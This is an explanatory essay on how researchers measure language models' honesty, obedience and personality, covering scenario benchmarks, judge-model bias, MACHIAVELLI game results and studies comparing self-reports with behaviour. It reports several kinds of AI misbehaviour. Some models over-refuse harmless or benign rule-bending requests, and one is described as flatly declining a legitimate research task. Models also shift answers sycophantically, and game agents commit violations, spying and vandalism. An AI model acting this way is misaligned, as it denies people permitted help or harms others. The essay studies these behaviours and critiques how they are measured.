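A score that only records whether the plumber received a false message treats the last three responses as equally honest, although in the last one the model lies to its own user. Opus 4.7's 24% compliance rate has the same problem, because the model could have responded to the other 76% of requests with honest alternatives, bare refusals or excuses. The Decoder's description suggests that outright refusals were common, at least where honesty was at stake.

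To find out whether a model refuses because of the lie or because of the task, a researcher can send each request in two versions. In the second version, Nadia still wants an email asking the plumber for more time, but a truthful one. If two models each comply with 24% of the requests for a lie, they get the same honesty score from the first version alone. But if one writes 95% of the truthful emails and the other only 45%, the first refuses mainly because of the lie, while the second often refuses such tasks even when they involve no lie.

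A third version could ask the assistant to break a rule without deceiving anyone, for example by passing on the plumber's private address to a neighbour. A model that refuses this as often as it refuses to lie may have a general tendency to follow rules. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this tendency is widespread. He thinks that training models to obey rules has the side effect of making them insist that users obey rules too, even absurd or unjust ones. Refusing to help someone get round a pointless rule would look dutiful in a test, but it has little to do with honesty.

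Some refusals are also more open to discussion than others. Shortly after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Lazar was preparing a study of such cases and asked Claude and OpenAI's Codex to help find people who had sought advice online about getting around bad rules. Codex flatly declined. Claude was also reluctant, but it explained its concerns and was reassured once Lazar had addressed them. This is one person's experience with older models, but a test that scored only the first reply could have recorded both as refusals.

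Obedience is hard to separate from consequentialism. A model that sends Nadia's false message gets +1, whether it weighed the overdraft fee against the plumber's wait or just did as it was told. The Decoder describes Grok as acting with little reflection, which fits obedience better than a concern for outcomes. To separate the two, some scenarios should have the user ask for the dutiful act when it would lead to a worse outcome, much as Meyer and colleagues used reversed questionnaire statements to detect response bias. For instance, Nadia might insist on paying the 180 euros today, as she promised, even though the plumber has told her he doesn't mind waiting and the overdraft fee would use up her food money. An obedient model would make the payment and score as dutiful, whereas a consequentialist one would advise her to wait. A model that complies in both kinds of scenario is obedient, whatever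 its average score.

The reasons a model gives do not reliably distinguish these cases. Lazar points out that understanding which actions the reasons support and being disposed to take them can each occur without the other, so the GPT-5 models' lack of moral language is weak evidence about how they act. These scenarios also do not test whether a model is honest about its own uncertainty, which requires comparing its stated confidence with how often it is right.

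### Judges from the companies under test

The three judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the test, and Opus 4.7 helps to judge its own responses. This could bias the scores, since language models tend to rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. Grok couldn't benefit from this bias because xAI has no judge on the panel.

Two features of the design limit the effect of favouritism. The judges match a response to a description that Brady wrote, which leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about how ethical the response is. And if two judges agree, the third can't change the result. If the judges from OpenAI and Google disagreed about 10 of Opus's 100 responses, for example, Opus could decide at most those 10, though that could still move a figure such as 24% by several points.

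As with Huang and Hadfi's observers, combining several judges doesn't remove a mistake that they all make. All three judges come from companies that train their models to decline some requests politely, so they might all mistake a polite evasion for a principled objection. Scoring each company's models with only the other companies' judges would reveal favouritism. Having people classify a sample of the responses would make shared mistakes easier to find.

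Brady, rather than the judges, decided what counts as a duty by assigning the scores to the clusters. Another philosopher might assign some of them differently. In Nadia's case, a consequentialist could well oppose the lie, because a plumber who finds out may never work for her again. A model that declined for this reason would still score −1.

### Story games and a random player

In Philosophy Bench, a user asks the model to break a duty. MACHIAVELLI, an older benchmark, instead gives the model a goal and records its actions as it pursues that goal. The model plays 30 text adventures, choosing from a list of actions in each scene, and is told to unlock as many achievements as possible. A language model labelled the harms in the stories in advance, and its labels correlate well with human ones.

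In 2026 a programmer rebuilt the benchmark for Inspect, a testing framework that the UK AI Security Institute helped to develop. Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* gives the results from June 2026. A player who chooses at random scores 100 by definition. Higher scores are better for achievements, and lower scores are better for the three kinds of harm.

| Model | Achievements | Power-seeking | Harm to wellbeing | Violations, such as killing and stealing |
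|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 99.0 | 101.6 | 92.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 101.1 | 100.0 | 93.5 |

Sonnet unlocked a third more achievements than the random player but committed only 8% fewer violations. Qwen3-4B, a very small model the programmer used to try out the code, did about as well on violations as the two Claude models. The programmer also tested an Opus model and looked at particular harms separately. The models were often no better than the random player, and in a couple of cases significantly worse. Opus did badly on vandalism and Sonnet on spying.

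It is too early to conclude that Claude approves of spying. Each model played each game only once, and Opus played only 24 of the 30 because the programmer ran out of credits. With several models and many kinds of harm, one or two bad results could easily be chance. The Claude models also chose their actions through Inspect's own multiple-choice format, a slight change from the original method. The format can affect scores because the original benchmark substitutes a random action whenever a model fails to give a valid number. If a model often broke the format, its scores would move towards 100 on every measure, whatever its tendencies.

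The most serious limit for measuring honesty is that the model's input includes only the current scene. Suppose a guard asks the protagonist where he was last night, and one option is "At home." Whether this is a lie depends on an earlier scene, which the input leaves out. The model may choose the answer when nothing in its input shows that it is false, and the benchmark could still count the choice as deception.

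The games also mix obedience with the other traits, just as Nadia's request does. The model has instructions to collect achievements, some of which may require theft or deceit. Sonnet's violations could also partly result from playing well, since a player that gets further in the story may have more chances to do harm than a random player that gets stuck early. Running the same games without the instruction to collect achievements would show how many of the violations come from pursuing that goal.

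## Whether models behave as they describe themselves

Scenario tests such as SocialEval and STAR take a lot of human work. A model can fill in a 44-statement questionnaire in minutes, so a questionnaire would be a convenient substitute if models behaved as they describe themselves. STAR's comparison of self-ratings with advice suggests that they often don't. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 look at other kinds of behaviour, and each of the later two rules out a possible explanation for why questionnaires fail to predict behaviour.

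### Card games, dilemmas and word lists

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used two questionnaires written for people, the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. They first compared six small models before and after alignment training. After training, the models' answers varied about 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation. The models also rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

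The researchers then gave 12 trained models, from the tiny Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Tendency | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card costs points and ends the game. | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference |
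| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then gets it again from a user who prefers the opposite answer | Share of answers that change |
| Honesty (calibration) | Answers a factual question in one word and states its confidence from 0 to 10 | Confidence minus accuracy |
| Honesty (consistency) | Sees the question and its own answer again and restates its confidence | Agreement between the two confidence ratings |

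The sycophancy score probably includes some answers that would have changed anyway. Repeating the dilemmas without the user's opinion would show how many.

### Honesty as calibrated confidence

In the scenario about Nadia's invoice, honesty means not misleading the plumber. Han and colleagues instead measured whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that answers ten questions with an average confidence of 9 out of 10 but gets only six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. This isn't lying, but a user who relies on the stated confidence will trust too many wrong answers.

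A model that states a confidence of 6 for every question and gets six out of ten right has no gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The *Brier score* penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The model that always states 6 scores 0.24. A model that stated 9 for its six right answers and 1.5 for its four wrong ones would also average 6, but it would score 0.015.

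Consistency on review is a weaker sign of honesty, because a model that states 10 for everything is perfectly consistent. Only the second prompt includes an instruction to answer 0 if the model doesn't know, so some of the change in confidence may come from the wording.

### How often self-reports predicted behaviour

For most pairs of trait and task, research on humans suggests which direction the relationship should run. Extraverted people, for example, tend to take more risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. Han and colleagues tested whether the models followed the same pattern. Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, three times for each combination of three short system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words).

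About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction seen in humans, about what chance would produce. That share was 75% for agreeableness and 30% for neuroticism. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases and was the only model that clearly beat chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%. Pooling the models didn't produce a clearer pattern. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the small models but more among the large ones.

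Chance alone would make only about 5% of the links significant, so the self-reports may have some relation to behaviour, though not the one expected from human psychology. Links were also hard to detect because trait scores within one model vary little, since they differ only through small changes in the settings. Even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly.

Han and colleagues also assigned personas in two of the tasks, an agreeable one ("agreeable, supportive, compassionate") in the sycophancy task and a self-regulated one in the card game. Then they calculated how well a score predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. When the self-rating for agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the prompt contained the agreeable persona were roughly 37 to 81 times as high, depending on the persona's wording. When sycophancy was one standard deviation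 higher, the odds were only 0.95 to 1.4 times as high.

The self-regulated persona gave a similar result. It clearly raised self-ratings of self-regulation, and those of conscientiousness even more, but its presence couldn't be detected from the number of cards. The study doesn't show how a persona would affect honesty or implicit bias.

Personas can still change behaviour. In Okada and colleagues' study, short texts about taking or avoiding risks pushed the agents' risk parameter to opposite ends of its range. Those texts mention risk directly, whereas a description of someone with good self-control doesn't imply any particular number of cards. Perhaps a persona changes behaviour mainly when the model can easily work out the action from the description.

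### Three changes to the experiment

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, asked whether the first experiment used the wrong questions under the wrong conditions. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on the same kinds of task and varied three factors with two levels each, giving eight combinations.

The first factor is the questionnaire. The researchers compared the Big Five Inventory with questions based on the *Theory of Planned Behavior*. According to this psychological theory, intention is the most direct predictor of an action, and it depends on a person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. The questions therefore name the action and the setting. A Big Five statement might describe someone as cautious, while with the new questions the researchers ask whether the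 model intends to flip cards carefully in this game. In people, intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47.

For each task, the models rated two contrasting policies on a scale from 1 to 7. In the card game, the policies were to avoid losses or to seek gains. In the sycophancy task, they were to judge independently or to defer when uncertain. The researchers scored how closely the models' behaviour matched each policy and correlated these scores with the ratings.

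The second factor is whether the model did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire. In half of the runs it did, so its answers were still part of its input, but it had no instruction to be consistent with them. In the other half, the task began in a new conversation. This is the more realistic test, because a deployed model normally doesn't have its questionnaire answers in its input.

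The third factor is the source of variation between runs, which a correlation within one model requires. The researchers varied the runs using either 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, or 30 personas from a public collection.

### When self-report did predict behaviour

The table shows average correlations for the new questions, using attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

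| Task | Same conversation, varied settings | Separate conversations, varied settings | Separate conversations, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and, more weakly, risk-taking when the answers stayed in the conversation. The average correlation over these three tasks was 0.40, similar to the human figure. Big Five traits did not predict behavior on these tasks under the same conditions, and even the best trait had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07. Three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

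The link for sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in separate conversations. When they shared a conversation, answering the questionnaire changed how the models then behaved. Models that had just rated the policy of independent judgement almost never changed their answers to give in to the user. They gave in 43% of the time after rating the policy of deferring, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation.

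Even the Big Five Inventory, which doesn't mention deferring to anyone, lowered the rate from 55% to 17% and raised the average number of cards from 8.9 to 13.2. A researcher who wants to measure default behaviour should therefore never put a questionnaire and a scenario in the same conversation, even if the two seem unrelated.

When the conversations were separate, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation: Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66). Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The average of 0.53 for honesty also depends on a few models. Three had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven had correlations of 0.15 or below.

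Personas made the self-reports steadier but didn't restore their link with behaviour. In 75% of model-task combinations, the ratings agreed better between conversations than they had with varied settings. But none of the nine models that had lost the link regained it. For honesty, personas weakened the correlation, mainly in the three models where it had been strong. For sycophancy, the correlation improved slightly but may well be zero. For risk-taking and implicit bias, personas made no clear difference.

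### Two clusters instead of a trend

Some of these correlations mean less than they seem to. Suppose a model rates independent judgement at 6 and deferring at 3 in all 27 runs, and its behaviour matches the first policy 90% of the time and the second 10%. A plot of the 54 ratings against behaviour would show two tight clusters and a correlation close to 1. Within each cluster, though, the ratings would not predict behaviour. The 54 points would support only one finding, that the model gives a higher rating to the policy that better fits what it does.

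The data for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias show this pattern, but in the card game behaviour also rose with the ratings inside each cluster. Kocielnik and colleagues also correlated the difference between a run's two ratings with the difference between its two behaviour scores. The correlation for risk-taking rose to 0.46, while the one for sycophancy fell to −0.02. The risk-taking result, although the smallest positive correlation in the same-conversation column, is therefore the best evidence that a self-report tracks changes in behaviour, at least within a conversation.

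The clusters also suggest a simple explanation for the negative correlation in implicit bias. If models endorse unbiased sorting and then sort by stereotype regardless of the ratings they have just given, the correlation will be negative even if they aren't trying to suppress a prejudice. The models' word sorting hardly changed between conversations (a correlation of 0.98), which fits this explanation better than Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it.

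All of these figures compare runs of the same model, whereas a trait profile compares models with each other. The study included only 11 models, so it provides little evidence about differences between them. Among the main measures from the new questionnaire, only the intention ratings for the card game significantly predicted differences between models, and the effect was small (0.24). Big Five neuroticism was a stronger predictor in the card game (0.63), with models that rated themselves as more neurotic taking fewer risks. But models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern. A researcher would have to know the direction of such a link in advance to use it, and findings from human psychology don't reliably predict that direction.

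### A questionnaire written for language models

Chatbots' self-reports may be inaccurate only because extraversion and neuroticism are the wrong categories for them, in which case better categories could make the self-reports accurate. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

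Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5 and 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, starting a new conversation each time. He then applied factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, to the 240 statements. The five resulting groups, or factors, together contained 100 of the statements.

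The factors passed the usual internal checks. Their *internal consistency*, which is close to 1 when the models rank in much the same order on every statement in a factor, was at least 0.93. Nearly the same factors appeared when Contreras analysed the first 15 and the last 15 answers separately. But Meyer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a response bias can also produce high internal consistency, so the comparison with behaviour was the more important test.

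To test whether models behave as they describe themselves, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations, that invite the behaviours without requiring them. Each model answered every request five times, which gave 2,500 responses. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on all five factors, and no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses, with a median of 37 ratings per model.

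| Factor | What high scorers do | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt, structure and engage | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | Stay in scope, withhold judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Act cautiously, refuse ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
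| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Contreras found almost no correlation, on average, between a model's self-report and people's ratings of its behaviour. The mean correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), which rules out even a moderate link on average. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

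Verbosity is a partial exception, but its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and was slightly better at predicting unrequested offers of further help (0.35). So if the self-ratings capture anything here, it is probably a habit of adding extras rather than the length of answers.

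When scenario items and questionnaire statements covered the same tendency, they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. At most one of the two rankings can be right. The scenarios are still a form of self-report, because the model picks the response it would be most likely to give. The result casts doubt on whether a questionnaire can be repaired just by turning its statements into multiple-choice situations.

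The behaviour samples are also limited. Each factor had only four requests of its own, and a request for a restaurant recommendation gives a cautious model little reason to refuse.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Low correlations don't always mean a weak relationship. If a model has only a few dozen ratings, luck determines part of its average, and even a perfectly accurate self-report would match that average poorly. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this. Random errors in two measurements shrink the correlation between them as follows:

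observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed about the models. He then adjusted the estimate upwards because each half has fewer ratings than the full set. For guardedness, the reliability of the ratings was 0.62 and the internal consistency of the self-report was 0.936. Even a perfect relationship between the two would therefore produce an observed correlation of only about 0.76, the square root of 0.62 × 0.936.

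Correcting for noise in the human ratings, by dividing by 0.76, changes the observed correlation from −0.14 to −0.18, so noisy ratings can't explain why self-reported caution failed to match the caution people noticed. Guardedness is the study's strongest case against self-report because the human ratings were more reliable for it than for any other factor.

The correction raises the correlation for verbosity substantially, from 0.40 to 0.71, because the human ratings of that trait were much less reliable (0.31). It also enlarges the uncertainty by the same factor, so the interval around this seemingly strong correlation would stretch from about −0.3 to above 1, the highest value a correlation can take. With so few models and such noisy ratings, self-reported verbosity could be anywhere from worthless to quite accurate.

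### How far judge models agree with people

Noise in the human ratings partly limits their average correlation with the judges' ratings, which is 0.51. Correcting for that noise alone gives about 0.80 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. In scenario tests, a judge model therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for people when rating guardedness, but a poor one when rating deference. The judges also agreed with each other less than Contreras had planned for on three of the five factors.

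Judges and people can interpret the same word differently. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with a response's word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. People may not consider a long answer verbose if the details are useful.

The most surprising result is that models' self-reports of responsiveness, which covers most of what makes a chatbot seem like a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. This happened even though judges and people agreed fairly well (0.59), and correcting for unreliability raises the 0.18 to just 0.26. Similar training may have given the judges and the tested models similar ideas of a good assistant, which people only partly share. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the result, since the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras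 controlled for them.

If this is right, a researcher who validated a questionnaire against judge models would find a respectable correlation of 0.53 and wrongly conclude that the questionnaire works.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, with no correction for the number of factors. Across five unrelated factors with no real differences, the same test would give at least one result this extreme about one time in five.

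He also checked whether the three measures could all reflect one underlying quality, with independent errors. Let a, b and c be the correlations of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings with that quality. The self-reports would then correlate with the judges' ratings at ab and with the human ratings at ac, and the judges' ratings would correlate with the human ratings at bc. Multiplying ab by bc gives ab²c, which can't be larger than ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31.

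The observed 0.18 is lower than this, but the difference could be due to chance, since with 25 models its confidence interval includes zero. The effective sample is also smaller than 25, because models from the same developer resemble each other. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80% probability would take about 50 models.

### Using questionnaires and judges

Han and colleagues' results give good reason not to infer a specific behaviour from a Big Five score. They also show that a company can't check a persona with a questionnaire, because the persona may change the model's answers but little of its behaviour. The study provides less evidence about how well self-reports distinguish one model from another. It doesn't involve judge models, because all its tasks have fixed answers that a program can score.

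Kocielnik and colleagues allow that models' self-ratings may be useful for specific questions. If a model's ratings have predicted its behaviour on a task in separate conversations, a developer might use them for quick checks between full tests. But the developer has to run the behavioural task first to find out whether the ratings predict that model's behaviour. The savings may also be small, since the whole experiment, with about 103,000 model calls, cost around $200, including the behavioural tasks.

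Questionnaires can still be useful for studying how models describe themselves. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) treat the self-ratings of 22 models as products of the same training that shapes behaviour, not as neutral measurements of that behaviour.

When a judge scores the scenarios, Contreras's results support checking its ratings against human ratings separately for each trait, since a judge that rates caution well may rate deference badly. This needn't be expensive, as he paid his human raters $2.50 per session, or about $380 in total if each took part once.

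## The same decisions told as different stories

A model might correct Nadia's invoice but keep quiet about the dented rental car. The stories differ, but so do the decisions, because the sum at stake, the person who loses it and the risk of discovery aren't the same. To measure the effect of the story alone, a researcher has to keep the decision fixed and change only the story.

### Three investigations with the same rules

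In a 2026 experiment, researchers built three text games with the same structure. The model plays a school student tracing a disease, a support engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a crime. Each game has four stages, six locations and the same limits on resources. The model can move, read, talk or test. Testing means examining an item in the disease game, running a diagnostic in the computer game and checking an alibi in the crime game.

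Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b) played each of the three games with ten personas, such as one that prefers to learn through conversation and another that reads carefully and verifies key facts. Each game had seven scenarios, and the researchers ran every combination three times, which gives 3 × 10 × 3 × 7 × 3 = 1,890 sessions.

If the rules are the same, an extra stage or a missing option can't explain a different mix of actions. The table gives the share of each type of action, averaged over the three models. Most of the remaining actions were moves.

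| Story | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 24% | 33% | 4% |
| Computer fault | 58% | 7% | 6% |
| Crime | 40% | 18% | 16% |

All three models questioned people about the disease, read up on the computer fault and did most of their testing in the crime story.

The games aren't perfectly matched. The computer game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to explain a fall in talking from 33% to 7%. A bigger problem is that each story also gives the model a job. Reading logs is part of an engineer's job, so part of the "story" effect may come from the assigned role. Reading was also associated with more success in the computer game for all three models, so some of the adjustment was sensible.

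### What a share of variance means

The researchers compared the story with the persona by the *share of variance* each explains. This is the fraction of a score's total variation that would remain if every session had exactly its group's average score.

Suppose a sociable persona spends 35% of its actions talking in the disease story and 11% in the computer story, while a quiet persona spends 29% and 5%. The overall average is 20%. The four scores differ from it by 15, −9, 9 and −15 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 612. The story averages are 32% and 8%, each 12 points from the overall average. Replacing each score with its story's average gives a sum of squares of 4 × 12² = 576, so the story explains 94% of the variation. The persona averages are 23% and 17%, each 3 points from the overall average, so the same calculation gives 4 × 3² = 36, or 6% of the variation,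 one-sixteenth of what the story explains.

In the real data, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Other statistical tests on all 12 combinations of model and action type, including moves, gave overwhelming evidence of a story effect in 11 and weaker evidence in one.

But in the made-up example, the sociable persona talks 6 points more than the quiet one in *both* stories. A share of variance can be small because the story raises or lowers everyone's scores together, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a character behaves inconsistently.

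The shares also depend on what an experiment varies. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), a situational judgment test, the scenario explained 39% of the variation and the persona 4%. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the persona explained about 90% of the variation in observers' ratings, but that study varied how intensely the personas expressed the characteristic being rated. The ten learning-style personas here are much more alike, so the figure of 5 to 31 is specific to them and to these stories.

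### Recognising a persona in a new story

The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on 16 features of each session. These included the four action shares, the number of turns per stage and how often the model returned to a location. The classifier identified the story almost every time, even without the action shares (99.7–100%).

A classifier trained and tested on the same story picked the right persona out of ten in 25% to 39% of cases, well above the 10% expected from guessing. When the researchers trained it on one story and tested it on another, accuracy fell to 10.4%.

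The classifier's mistakes suggest that the personas had not vanished. After training on the computer story, it labelled 97% of the disease sessions as the sociable persona. Models talk so much more in the disease story that nearly all of them look sociable by the standards of the computer story. This doesn't explain every case, because the classifier also favoured the sociable persona when it was trained on the disease story and tested on the computer story. Still, a classifier that relies on absolute levels can fail even if the personas keep their differences.

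### The Behavioural Consistency Index

The *Behavioural Consistency Index* (BCI) corrects for those levels. For each persona and each feature, the researchers first measure how far the persona lies from the average of the story it is in:

z = (persona's average − story's average) / story's standard deviation

This standardisation keeps a persona that talks more than others in every story from looking inconsistent just because its talking drops sharply in the computer game. It also keeps features with large values, such as turns per stage, from outweighing features that are fractions.

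Each persona now has a list of 16 z-scores per story. The researchers correlate these lists for every pair of stories and take the mean:

BCI = (r_disease,computer + r_disease,crime + r_computer,crime) / 3

A persona's BCI is near 1 if it departs from the average in the same ways in every story, and about 0 if its departures in one story are unrelated to those in another. With GPT-4o, the sociable persona had correlations of −0.23, 0.13 and 0.76, so its BCI was 0.22. With Llama, its BCI was 0.80.

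Some personas carried over from one story to another, but this depended heavily on the model. No persona scored above 0.28 with GPT-4o, and the ranking of the personas differed greatly between models. The index also ignores the size of the departures, so a persona that is only faintly visible in one story can still score high if the pattern of departures matches.

### Words that name an action

The researchers attribute the differences between personas to *behavioural anchors*, words in a persona that directly match an available action. "Conversation" matches talking, which is possible in all three games, but "high-level thinking" doesn't match any particular action.

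They counted a feature as an anchor if a persona departed from the story's average on it by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction in all three stories. The number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in BCI across the 30 combinations of model and persona. This is nearly circular, since departures in the same direction also raise the BCI.

An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers rewrote the sociable persona for GPT-4o without its concrete words, so that learning through conversation and discussion became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and ran 63 sessions with each version. The BCI fell from 0.22 to 0.01, a drop of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). In the computer story, the persona's talking fell from 0.88 to 0.34 standard deviations above average.

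The 95% drop is less conclusive than its size suggests, because the starting value was low and most of the change came from one pair of stories. The new wording is also much harder to read. A plain-English version that avoided naming an action would show whether the drop came from the anchor or the change in clarity.

The researchers repeated the test with a persona that wants to examine every resource once, and its BCI fell from 0.86 to 0.37. But in their main results for GPT-4o, the same persona has a BCI of about 0. Until someone explains that difference, the second test adds little. The number of action words in a persona didn't reliably predict whether a classifier would recognise the persona in a new story.

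Direct instructions didn't cancel the story's effect either. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use one type of action at least 60% of the time, that type became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points, about as much as before. The story's effect doesn't seem to depend on the names of the actions, since replacing "talk" and the other verbs with codes raised talking in the disease story from 31% to 52%. That test had only seven sessions per story.

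### From investigative habits to traits

The experiment measures investigative habits, such as talking to a witness instead of reading a file, rather than honesty or altruism. The same trait can also lead to different acts. *From Representations to Behaviors* gives the example of agreeableness, which may appear as reassurance in one situation and compromise in another. Likewise, a thorough investigator might read the logs in one game and question everyone in the next. The experiment also compares assigned characters, so it doesn't show whether the models' default behaviours keep their order when the story changes.

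It does show that a story can change behavior a great deal while the rules stay the same. A trait profile based on one kind of story may therefore not carry over to another. Applying this to moral traits is an inference, though results from economic games support it.

In such games, the researcher can define "the same decision" exactly. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) calls two stories payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and each combination of actions gives each player the same payoff in both stories. It reanalyses results from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of runs when the story was a business meeting and in 98.7% when it was a conversation between friends.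 For GPT-3.5, the rates were 9% and 32%.

These are very old models, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to read the rates off published charts, but misreading a chart couldn't produce a gap of 99 points. It is less clear that the decision was the same. A player may expect a friend to cooperate, or may care what happens to the friend, and the payoffs don't include either of these.

Some stories make little difference to how models compare. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public-goods game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 94% of its tokens, while the share of free riders with o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%. Llama was more cooperative in both versions, so a profile based on either would have ranked the two correctly.

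The best evidence on current models concerns risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models without personas a choice between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble. They first described the choices only in numbers, to estimate how each model responds to the size and spread of a gamble. Then they tested 21 versions that added a recipient, a consequence or a full story, and checked whether each model's choices differed from those predicted by the estimates.

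| Older model | Versions that shifted its choices | Newer model | Versions that shifted its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 |

The three-story experiment also included GPT-4o, whose sensitivity there may be weak evidence about its successors. For all three newer models, only the version about investing a teachers' pension fund made a difference.

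Claude Opus 5, by contrast, became more cautious in nine of the 13 full stories. In one, it could accept a framework that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on getting either 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and argued that an AI shouldn't win autonomy on a coin flip. That is an opinion about oversight more than a dislike of risk, so the story added a second trait to the test.

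The newer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models are steady mainly because they compute the average payoff and choose accordingly. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older models usually computed it too, but more often chose against it because of the story. There is no such formula for honesty, so models may not be as steady there. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked models to choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The task shifted the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33 of 60 comparisons and those of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in only 15.

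### A matched test of honesty

A trait study would need to combine the matched stories of the three games with the default behaviour that Mikaelson and colleagues measured. To measure honesty, the researcher could start with Nadia's decision about whether to point out that her invoice is 162 euros too low. The researcher could then rewrite the same decision to involve a plumber, a hotel or a dentist, and add a bare version about "party A" and "party B".

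The amounts have to stay the same across stories, because in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), changing only the size of the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma substantially altered how often models cooperated. The consequences also have to be equally serious. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests whether models behave appropriately in professional settings and reports a rate of 94% when the stakes were high and 83% when they were low, with one of the clearest differences in medical honesty. Explicitly naming the profession changed the rate by only one point. Human raters could check whether the dentist and the plumber seem equally easy to deceive, able to bear the loss and deserving of the truth.

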